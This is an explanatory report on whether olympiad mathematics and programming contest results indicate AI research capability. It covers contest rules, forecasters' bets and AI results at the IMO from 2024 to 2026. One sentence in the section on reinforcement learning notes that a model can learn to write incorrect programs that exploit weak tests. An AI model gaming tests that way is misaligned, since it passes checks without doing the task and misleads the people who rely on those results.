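# Olympiad mathematics and competitive programming as indicators of research capability

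## The contests, the ratings and what makes a good indicator

Olympiad mathematics and competitive programming are timed contests in which people solve short, hard problems whose solutions the organisers already know. The best-known mathematics contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), held yearly for school students. Competitive programming has a similar olympiad for school students, a championship for university students, and websites that hold contests all year. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have often treated contest results as milestones, largely because it is easy to check whether a system has reached, for example, the gold-medal score. They mostly cared whether AI could do research mathematics and real software engineering. This report calls the medal or rating the indicator, meaning a measurable result that serves as evidence about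 something harder to measure, and calls the research or engineering ability the target.

How well a medal indicates research capability depends on details such as who marks the work and what counts as gold in a given year.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Romania hosted the first IMO in 1959, with seven countries taking part. The 2026 contest in Shanghai drew 666 students from 117 countries, a record according to *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises the US team. Each country sends up to six students, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), students sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and lasting four and a half hours. They work alone with writing and drawing instruments, and without books, calculators or computers. Each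 problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Only a few students reach it in a typical year, and in some years nobody does, according to the IMO's overview.

The participating countries propose the problems, and a Jury of their team leaders chooses six from a shortlist. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem. The research group Epoch AI (2025) judged that the easy ones might be routine for a competent mathematics undergraduate, while the hard ones sometimes give professional mathematicians serious trouble.

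All six problems require a written proof that a claim holds in every possible case, and expert markers judge it. Problem 1 of 2026 is a relatively easy example. A blackboard holds 2026 whole numbers greater than 1. In each move, a player picks two numbers greater than 1 and replaces them with their greatest common divisor and with their least common multiple divided by that divisor. The player continues until no move is possible. Students had to prove that exactly one number greater than 1 always remains, and that this number, M, is the same whatever moves the player chose. If the board held only 8 and 4, for instance, they would become 4 and 2, then 2 and 2, then 2 and 1, so M would be 2.

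*IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) gives a proof that takes about half a page. If m and n have no common factor, the move turns one of them into a 1, which never changes again. Any other move reduces the product of the numbers on the board. Neither can happen forever, so the moves stop, and since no move turns both numbers into 1, at least one number greater than 1 remains. For the second claim, the proof takes a prime p and counts how many times it divides each number. If the counts for m and n are x and y, with x no larger than y, the move changes them to x and y − x. Since gcd(x, y − x) = gcd(x, y), the greatest common divisor of all 2026 counts never changes. At the end only M can be divisible by p, so its count must equal that greatest common divisor. In the small example, 2 divides 8 three times and 4 twice, and the greatest common divisor of 3 and 2 is 1, so M contains a single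 factor of 2. The argument is short, and most of the difficulty for a student is thinking of counting prime factors.

Some Olympiad problems ask only for a proof, so there is no final answer for a machine to compare with an answer key. Others ask for a value, but a student who finds the right value without proving it gets at most one point out of seven, as Epoch AI noted. People therefore do the marking. The host's markers and the student's team leaders assess each script separately, using a scheme the Jury has approved, and then meet to agree on a score.

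A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable programming language, and the most relevant here is Lean. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl explained that a mathematician given a stranger's proof in Lean would need to understand only the terms in the theorem's statement and could leave the logic to the software. A person still has to check the statement carefully, because a valid proof of a mistranslated problem is of little use.

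The score that earns a medal changes every year. Under the regulations, no more than half the students receive medals unless two thirds of the Jury agree to exceed that limit, and gold, silver and bronze should be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. According to *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), Jury members have since 2015 voted on charts that show how many medals each option would give but not the scores, so that leaders find it harder to favour their own students. In 2026 half the field was 333 students, but because of ties the Jury had to award either 313 medals or 349. It chose 349, with 55 gold, 105 silver and 189 bronze. The cut-offs were 29, 23 and 16 points (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2026 results*, 2026).

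Gold in 2026 therefore meant finishing in about the top 8% of that year's students, with the equivalent of four complete solutions plus one point. Four complete solutions were enough in three of the ten years before 2025, and the other seven years required five. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for AI on these grounds. Different problems are hard for machines and students, and only the students' scores affect the cut-off, so a machine could win gold in a year when the problems suited it and miss gold the next year without getting any worse. The list of problems a system solved is much more informative than the colour of its medal.

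### Programming contests

In a programming contest, the entrant reads a precise description of a task and submits a program. A judging system runs the program on inputs the entrant has never seen, checks the outputs, and stops any run that exceeds a limit on time or memory. These limits are a large part of the difficulty. Suppose the task is to find two numbers in a list of a million that add up to a given total. Comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, too many to finish in a few seconds. Sorting the list first reduces the work to some tens of millions of steps, so a program that sorts passes, while one that compares every pair fails even though it is correct.

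The school-level contest is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), to which each country sends up to four students. Under the IOI's (2026) rules, they have five hours on each of two days to attempt three tasks worth 100 points each. Each task is divided into subtasks, and a program's score on a subtask is normally its worst score on any test within it, so a student who overlooks one case can lose all the points for that subtask. Students may submit up to 50 times per task and keep their best result on each subtask. The IOI's *Regulations* (2024) set the medal cut-offs by formula, without debate by a jury. The gold cut-off is the highest score that at least a twelfth of the contestants reach. The silver and bronze cut-offs are set the same way, using a quarter and a half of the contestants.

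University students compete in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Under the ICPC's rules, three teammates at the world finals share one computer for five hours and typically face ten or more problems. The judges accept or reject each program, with no partial credit. Teams rank by the number of problems solved and then by total time, which includes 20 extra minutes for each rejected attempt at a problem they later solved. The top four teams win gold medals regardless of how many problems they solved.

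Codeforces is a website where anyone can enter regular rounds. Under the default rules that its founder, MikeMirzayanov, posted, a round lasts two hours and has five problems, and each solution must fit in a single file. Speed counts for a lot. A guide by the user djm03178 gives the points for solving a problem of initial value x at minute t, in a round of d minutes, after w wrong submissions:

$$\max\left(0.3x,\; x - \left\lfloor \frac{120\,x\,t}{250\,d} \right\rfloor - 50w\right)$$

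In a two-hour Codeforces round, a 500-point problem solved after half an hour and one failed attempt earns 390 points, which is 500 minus 60 for the time taken and 50 for the failed attempt. The site uses results like these to calculate each entrant's Codeforces rating, a number on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess.

Codeforces also illustrates the limits of hidden tests. During a standard round, the system runs each program on only a small set of "pretests", and it runs the full set afterwards. While the round is open, entrants who have locked in their own solution can read other people's code and submit an input they think will break it. A successful "hack" earns 100 points, and a failed one loses 50. Hacks can succeed because a program that passes the pretests may still be wrong. Even the full set of tests is only a finite sample of inputs, so an "accepted" program has weaker support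 than a theorem with a checked proof.

AtCoder, a Japanese site, runs two kinds of contest. Its algorithm contests work much like the others. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026) had five tasks, worth between 900 and 2,500 points, over seven hours. According to AtCoder's page for its first Masters Championship final, its heuristic contests use problems whose best solution is very hard to find, and the aim is to do better than everyone else. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) set one problem over two days, decided the final ranking on fresh inputs, and included an exhibition match against an AI agent from OpenAI. This is probably the contest format closest to practical engineering, where there is no "accepted" verdict and a better design may always exist.

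### How models train on problems like these

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then often improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming an automatic checker can supply the reward, by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as

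$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

Here y is the model's attempt and y* the known answer, so the first term falls as the model gets more problems right. The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and hard for the model to manipulate. That seems right for numerical answers but a bit generous for code, because a model can learn to write incorrect programs that exploit weak tests, as the *Guide* points out.

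Past contests are nearly ideal material for this kind of training because their problems are precisely worded and come with answers or tests. There is less such material for written proofs, and in mid-2025 Epoch AI thought this was why models that did well on short-answer mathematics still struggled with olympiad problems.

An AI contest result also usually depends on the scaffold as well as the model. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and a budget. In one common arrangement, the model writes several solutions, grades them and submits the strongest. Riehl likened this to several students working separately and handing in only the best answers, and suspected that human scores would also rise if students could do this. The arrangement makes comparison with a single student unfair, but it matters less for judging whether AI can solve the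 problem at all.

### What makes an indicator good

Contest results are considered here as indicators of the ability to find and prove new mathematics and to build and maintain real software. Neither kind of work looks much like a contest. Riehl observed that a problem at the frontier of mathematics can take nine years, whereas the olympiad-style exam of her schooldays took nine hours. A Codeforces solution is one file that nobody needs to touch again after the round, but working software has many authors and has to survive years of changes. The contests' founders weren't trying to measure these abilities. The aims in the IMO's regulations are to find and encourage gifted young people, build friendships among mathematicians, exchange information about school syllabuses and promote mathematics.

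A contest score could be a good indicator of research capability in any of three ways. It could measure that capability directly, if the contest is a fair sample of research work. It could share a cause with research capability, so that whatever raises one tends to raise the other. Or high scores could reliably come before research capability, and so give warning of it even if nobody understands the connection.

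Among people, olympiad medals precede research success and plausibly share a cause with it. By Epoch AI's count, at least a third of the winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, won IMO medals when they were young. Only a tiny proportion of IMO medallists win a Fields Medal, since the 2026 IMO alone produced 349 medallists and at most four people win a Fields Medal every four years. An IMO medal is a poor direct measure of research capability. Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard, now a professor at Imperial College London, recalling that he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and "was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

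It isn't obvious that either of the weaker links carries over to machines. If a general improvement in reasoning raises both contest scores and research ability, they share a cause and the score is informative. But if developers train on thousands of contest-like problems, the score could rise without any change in research ability. Students do olympiads before research because of how schools and universities work, and AI developers follow no such curriculum, so the order in time may not carry over either.

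Two further problems can spoil a test that was once informative. The first is saturation, when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Two members of the US team and one member of the UK team scored 42, the maximum, at the 2026 IMO. One of the three may be a far stronger mathematician than the others, but their IMO scores can't show it. AI systems also reached the maximum that month. Heuristic contests mostly avoid this problem because they have no perfect score.

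The other is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test problems or their solutions. Chen's notes, with the blackboard problem and its proof, were online by 17 July 2026, the day after the second paper. A model trained on them could reproduce the proof from memory, and its seven points would be evidence of recall. To prevent contestants from having seen the problems before, the IMO requires new ones and keeps them secret until the contest ends. This also makes an olympiad that has just been held a much more reliable test of AI than an old one.

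Even when a contest problem is kept secret, a model may have read about related mathematics. Problem 3 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad was related to Gabriel graphs, a connection the organisers probably didn't expect any student to make. Epoch AI found that language models recognised the connection, though this wasn't enough for them to solve the problem. On another problem, knowing a similarly obscure result might replace the creative step that the organisers meant to test.

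## What forecasters took an olympiad gold medal to mean

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on the risks of advanced AI, looked for a prediction that they disagreed about and could check within a few years. Their main dispute was about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being a useful tool to being far more capable than people. Christiano expected it to be fairly gradual, while Yudkowsky thought it could be abrupt (a "hard takeoff"). Most predictions that followed from these views could be tested only very late. An AI winning an IMO gold medal by 2025 was one of the few events they could find that had a date and a public result, and to which they gave clearly different probabilities.

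### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

The probabilities began as casual estimates. Someone in the discussion mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins gold, would be met by 2025. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano started at 4%, then went through ten past papers and guessed which problems a very good theorem-proving program could solve. Gold looked unlikely to him in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and imaginable in two. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold.

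Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, raised his probability of gold to 8%. He gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. He usually counted problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 when problem 6 was of a type that is easier for machines.

He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a hard takeoff would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%, because gold would suggest that progress depends more on where people put engineering effort than on a slow, smooth increase in model size.

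These shifts are easier to compare as odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely it was if the hypothesis is true to how likely it was if the hypothesis is false. For the two hypotheses, Christiano's figures imply ratios of

$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.25/0.75} = 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.50/0.50}{0.30/0.70} \approx 2.3$$

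So he thought gold was about twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. Given his overall 8% chance of gold, that implies roughly 13% in the first case and 6% in the second. It also means that four years without a gold medal should have lowered his 25% estimate for transformative AI only to about 24%. A factor of two is modest evidence, since moving from 25% to 90% would take a factor of 27, or nearly five independent pieces of evidence this strong.

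The bet was for credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. The forecaster who gave the higher probability to what happened would gain the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as exactly 16%, he would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit if an AI won gold. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about 0.13 bits. Even if 16% was the true probability, Yudkowsky would gain only about 0.05 bits on average, because he would probably lose.

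One bit means that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. A commenter thought a factor of two was far too strong and suggested about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them and was weak evidence about their deeper models of AI. He called it "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He would learn little from a gold medal about the nature of intelligence, or about extrapolating trends, because AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. A gold medal would also be weak evidence against his view that progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in theorem proving.

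Commenters also pointed out that a machine could win gold in more than one way. A former juror of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest harder than the IMO, thought existing equation solvers could already do most geometry problems once someone had translated them into algebra. He wrote that in a year like 2015, a specialised program might score 35 points without anything like the ability needed for the combinatorics in problem 6. Christiano shared this worry, which explains why his two probabilities were so close together. He recalled in 2025 that he had mainly feared a traditional theorem prover would get lucky with an easy set of problems. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, one-off combinatorics problems.

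The 2025 result came by the route he had considered less likely. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's system was a general reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools. This seems to be better evidence of research capability than a win by a geometry solver would have been, but either would have settled the bet the same way.

It did not solve problem 6, and neither did Google DeepMind's system. Christiano had said that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". He gave no number for this case, so his scheme implies only a probability for 2040 somewhere between 25% and 40%. Silver or bronze would not have changed his estimate.

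The bet proved simple to judge, but only after Christiano had drafted long rules for it. He posted them before the 2025 contest on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. The system had to exist before 15 July and finish each day's paper within four and a half hours. It could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit, and partial credit didn't count. A company couldn't enter a hundred systems and report the best. The 15 July deadline mattered most, because Yudkowsky had at one point spoken only of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have given a 10% chance to a version that allowed later attempts at the 2025 paper.

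After the July results he confirmed that he had lost the bet. He had already written that public progress in mathematics since 2021 was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. One reader of the original post remarked that by then they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". This criticism is fair, because the bet settled whose forecast for gold was better but did little to resolve the argument about takeoff.

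### The $500 bet and the objection that olympiads aren't research

In 2023 a user of the forum LessWrong took a much stronger view of what gold would mean. He argued that once machines beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. He bet Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's research institute, $500 that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026. The 2025 medals came in time for him to win, but commenters had mostly criticized his reasoning rather than the date.

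Several forecasters said that olympiads are not research. One wrote that proving a major theorem autonomously takes quite different abilities. A former member of South Korea's IMO team noted that contest problems have to be solvable within the time limit, that the intended solution rarely exceeds a page, and that contestants know a solution exists. Researchers have none of these assurances, and often don't know whether the statement they are trying to prove is true.

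Christiano thought the last difference was small, at least for machines, because a program can look for a proof and a disproof in parallel, which only doubles the work. He thought the biggest gap was time, and estimated that the hardest research problems take 100 to 1,000 times as long as an IMO problem. At an hour and a half per olympiad problem, that is between a month and most of a year of full-time work. He guessed that 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms, would close the gap between IMO gold and AI that could transform research and development, provided that people also put a similar effort into building training data and feedback for research tasks. This is much more useful than the claim that "gold means research is near", because he identified what was missing and roughly estimated how much of one ingredient was needed.

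Another commenter argued that research in some areas is easier than the harder olympiad problems. Someone who knows a great many proven results can get far by combining them in fairly straightforward ways, but few people do this because the reading takes so long. If that was right, a model that had read everything might produce publishable research without first becoming a brilliant contestant. A third commenter expected AI to excel at mathematics without gaining general ability, as it had at chess and Go. Such a system might be useless at most real work, so the bettor could be right about research mathematics and still wrong about everything else.

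### The forecasts for the MATH dataset

The bet covered a single event, so it could show only that one man's forecast was better than the other's. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest that covered more outcomes. In August 2021 his group paid forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict the best AI score on several benchmarks in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of short-answer competition problems for high-school students that his group had recently published. The best model at the time scored 6.9%, while a computer science PhD student had scored about 75% and an IMO gold medallist about 90%.

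The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual figure, released on the day the forecast fell due, was 50.3%, far outside their 90% range. They had expected just over 50% in 2025, so after one year the field was three years ahead of their forecast.

| MATH score | June 2022 | June 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in August 2021 | 12.7% | 21% | 31% | 52% |

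In a workshop talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) said that progress had been much faster than the forecasters predicted. He considered whether they were just careless, since the average payout was only about $20 per question. But he had separately paid a well-regarded forecasting group around $2,500 to predict the score in 2026, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of even that forecast. Steinhardt had also found the original forecast for 2025 surprisingly high when it came out. The forecasters didn't underrate AI in general, since they expected more progress than there was on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering.

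After one bad year of forecasts for the MATH benchmark, Steinhardt's next forecast was close to the result. He made it in July 2022, when he had one steep jump in scores to learn from, and his follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the June 2023 score fell at his 41st percentile, slightly below the middle of his range.

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought that AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years (*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*). Their list of milestones included an IMO gold medal and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would lose if more than one milestone was reached by the end of 2025.

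After the 50.3% result, one of the pair put his chance of winning the bet at about half, yet his expected date for artificial general intelligence moved forward by only a few years. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, and when he downloaded the problems he decided they were relatively easy. That correction may well have been reasonable, but a forecaster who downgrades a test whenever a machine passes it will never learn much from tests. The only real protection is to write down the intended update beforehand, as Christiano did. Both men conceded the bet in 2023, before any AI had won IMO gold.

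### A bet on research itself

By March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu was arguing the other side. Daniel Litt, a number theorist and algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, had been mocking inflated claims about AI on social media, and Besiroglu proposed a bet on research mathematics itself. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu 2025) sets out the terms. By March 2030 the best models would have to be able to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in the field. They would have to work autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge.

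Besiroglu bet $250 against Litt's $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. With those stakes, Litt would break even on average if he had a 25% chance of losing, so he presumably thought his chance of losing was lower.

These terms require a lot that the gold medal did not. The work has to be new, the cost has to be comparable to a mathematician's, and Litt understood the bet to require an ability that could be repeated. Because the bet is about research itself, meeting these terms would also have large consequences without any inference from a contest result. One trader on the market calculated that, since the *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, a company could match the journal's annual output for $4 million at $100,000 per paper.

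The drawback was that there were no set criteria for judging the outcome. One trader worried that a company would claim success while hiding how much its staff had helped. Litt called the market "an imperfect proxy" for what he and Besiroglu had been discussing, whether AI would be better than top mathematicians at research. He wasn't sure what to do if models wrote great papers in some parts of number theory and not in others, but said he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win. He also said that if an AI autonomously proved something like the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers, that alone should count.

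Litt didn't take the July 2025 olympiad result as a sign that he was about to lose. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, he said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Like Riehl, he pointed out that good research takes much longer than a contest problem. He listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles, but added that some of them might be overcome soon.

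Seven months later, in February 2026, Litt expected to lose. He wrote in a statement, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Litt called this the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, "as opposed to as a leading indicator", according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. He conceded in early August, more than three years before the deadline, shortly after OpenAI announced ten more results.

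No AI-written paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, and Litt told Be Giant that the terms still hadn't been met. He paid because he was confident that they soon would be. In November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis. Alpöge had reportedly obtained the proof, which ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, from Anthropic's models. This was Litt's own example of an achievement big enough to settle the bet, although his version required the AI to work autonomously.

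A forecaster who took the 2025 gold as a sign that research was close would have been more accurate than Litt was that summer, but it's much less clear that they would have been right about the reason. Litt told Be Giant that he had expected models to do mathematics in a more human way, so that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write all of them. Instead, their best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". They still lacked many human skills and compensated with superhuman strengths. In 2025 he had already noticed that the models "knew everything" and wondered why they weren't doing better mathematics with that knowledge. The LessWrong commenter who expected models' wide reading to make some research easier for them than olympiad problems came closer to this explanation than anyone who relied on medals.

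*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a similar experience with a simpler forecast, made in January 2026, that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, with AI proving theorems every week, the forecast seemed clearly to have failed, but on inspection the case was "more ambiguous". Journals can take a year or more to referee a paper, and a human author may have helped in ways that nobody recorded. An IMO score is available within days, which is a large part of why forecasters kept using the medal, even those who, like Christiano, had said in advance how little it would tell them.

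## What an olympiad score measures

The best AI result at the IMO went from silver standard in 2024 to gold in 2025 and a perfect score in 2026. The conditions also changed a lot, so readers need to know who marked each attempt, how long the system had and how much computing it used to compare the results.

### From silver to a perfect score

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on that year's IMO problems. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 does the same for plane geometry in a language designed for geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points, one short of gold. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, scored the solutions under the IMO's rules. People had to translate the problems into formal language first. According to the company's statement, which Willison reproduced, the systems solved one problem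 within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Students get nine hours for all six.

AlphaProof's most notable success was problem 6, which hardly any students solved. The task is to prove that every function with one property also has another, and people solve it by building up general facts about such functions. Epoch AI found that AlphaProof instead applied the given property over and over in a long, tedious case analysis. The organisers' guide for markers has seven solutions, none of which resembles AlphaProof's. The system failed on both combinatorics problems, which don't seem to have a solution of this kind.

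Language models, which write proofs in ordinary language, were still much worse. In March 2025 the MathArena project, which tests models on contests as soon as they take place, gave them the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model tried each problem four times, and people marked the proofs. The first version of *MathArena* (2025) reports that even the best models scored below 25%. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, had solved one of the USAMO's medium-hard problems.

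Two months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points out of 42 at the IMO, having solved problems 1 to 5 completely and scored nothing on problem 6. Both systems worked from the official wording and within the students' time limits. OpenAI's system had no tools or internet access, according to the announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The IMO's own markers graded Google's proofs, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's at the company's request. Neither company said how much computing it had used. In MathArena's tests on the same problems, the models publicly available at the time all scored below 40%, even though MathArena generated 32 solutions for each attempt and had the model choose the best one through knockout rounds.

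The first perfect scores by AI models came in July 2026. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company known in English as RedNote, announced 42 points for dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family (Richard Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the papers, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Models Huawei, Xiaohongshu Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School*, Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that it sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

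Anthropic's unofficial test of Claude Opus 5 is better documented. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model had no tools or scaffold and could write up to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. It wrote four independent proofs for each problem. A proof counted as correct only if three AI models, two of them Anthropic's own, all accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. The model's knowledge ends in May 2026, two months before the contest, so it couldn't have memorised the solutions.

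### Comparing machines with contestants

In July 2025, as the first claims of gold-medal AI results appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao listed ways a team leader could make the olympiad easier without solving anything for the students. The leader could give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions more conveniently, allow software and textbooks, let all six students work together, or steer them away from dead ends. The leader could also submit only the best of the six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Tao thought that students who might not reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these changes. He concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with students, or with each other, unless someone other than the competitors had set the conditions. He declined to comment on results whose methods the companies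 hadn't disclosed beforehand.

DeepMind's silver-medal result in 2024 violated at least three of these conditions, because its systems had extra days, translated questions and proof software. The 2025 systems met all three, but neither company said how many attempts its system made in parallel or how it chose between them. The official process in 2026 covered human help and marking, but it presumably didn't stop a company from withholding a bad result.

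Epoch AI thought the extra days in 2024 hardly mattered, because engineers can usually speed up a working system later. Quiet withdrawals do matter, because they hide failures and make the systems look more reliable than they are.

### The 2025 problems one by one

The details of the 2025 gold show how little we can infer from a medal. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Evan Chen (2025), who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems in steps of five, with 50 as the effective maximum. He puts 25 at the centre of the scale. A problem with this rating fits comfortably as problem 2 or 5 at the IMO, and 25 is the lowest rating at which students from the top countries might conceivably struggle. The ratings are subjective and concern difficulty for people.

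Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) combined these ratings with a close reading of the two companies' proofs:

| 2025 problem | MOHS | For people | The AI proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight solves it | Correct, with a lot of algebra in place of the insight |
| 2, geometry | 20 | A long grind | Ground through it |
| 3, number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works | Same approach as people |
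| 4, number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases | Same approach as people |
| 5, algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works | Solved |
| 6, combinatorics | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction | Wrong answer or none |

The 2025 IMO had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty and one rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated that low, and only two other problems in that time were rated 50. The systems solved the five easier problems but not the sixth, which placed their ability somewhere between 25 and 50, a range that covers most hard IMO problems. Earlier results were already in that range. Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30 and AlphaProof had solved a problem 6 rated 40, so the 2025 contest could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof. The students' scores had a similar gap. Forty-six students scored exactly 35,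 the same as the systems, and five scored 42.

### Two of the solutions

Problem 1 was the easiest of the six for people. *IMO 2025* (2025) defines a line as "sunny" if it isn't horizontal, vertical or parallel to the line x + y = 0. The problem involves n different lines, where n is at least 3, that together pass through every point whose coordinates are positive whole numbers adding up to at most n + 1. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

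The points form a triangle with n points along each side, so 3n − 3 points lie on its edge. A line that doesn't run along a side meets the edge in at most two places, so n such lines cover at most 2n of these points. When n is 4 or more, 3n − 3 is greater than 2n, so one of the lines must run along a side. That line isn't sunny, so removing it and the points on it leaves a triangle with n − 1 points per side, n − 1 lines, and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces every case to n = 3, which has six points and three lines. *Notes on IMO 2025* (2026) settles this case by listing the possibilities, which shows that the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3. For example, three sunny lines work if they join (1,1) to (2,2), (1,2) to (3,1), and (1,3) to (2,1).

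A person can see that the smaller triangle has the same shape as the larger one, and Chen's solution covers this step in a sentence. OpenAI's and Google's systems each used paragraphs of algebra for it. Epoch AI suspected that the models lacked spatial intuition and needed extra thinking time to compensate. None of the public models that MathArena tested solved this problem, though one solved problem 3, which Chen rated 20 points harder. How hard people find a problem can evidently be a poor guide to whether a machine will solve it.

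Problem 3 concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers and satisfy, for every a and b,

$$f(a) \;\text{ divides }\; b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$$

The task is to find the smallest c such that f(n) is never more than cn. Chen's solution has five steps, and nearly all of the work is choosing values for a and b.

1. Setting a = b = n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. For a prime p, f(p) must therefore be 1 or a power of p.
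2. Suppose f(p) is greater than 1 for some odd prime p. Setting a = p and using Fermat's little theorem shows that b and f(b) leave the same remainder on division by p, for every b. If this happens for infinitely many primes, f(b) must equal b. If it happens for only finitely many, there is a prime q with f(q) = 1 that doesn't leave remainder 1 on division by p, which is a contradiction. So either f(n) = n for all n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
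3. In the second case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). By step 1, r also divides n. Setting a = n and b = r shows that r divides rⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is always a power of 2.
4. If n is odd, f(n) must be 1. If n is even, setting b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1, and the largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest power of 2 that divides n. So f(n) is at most 4n.
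5. The bound is exact. Let f(n) be 1 for odd n, 16 for n = 4, and 2 for every other even n. This satisfies the condition, and f(4) = 4 × 4.

A student has to know some number theory and avoid mistakes, but each substitution is a natural thing to try. The AI proofs followed the same path with small variations.

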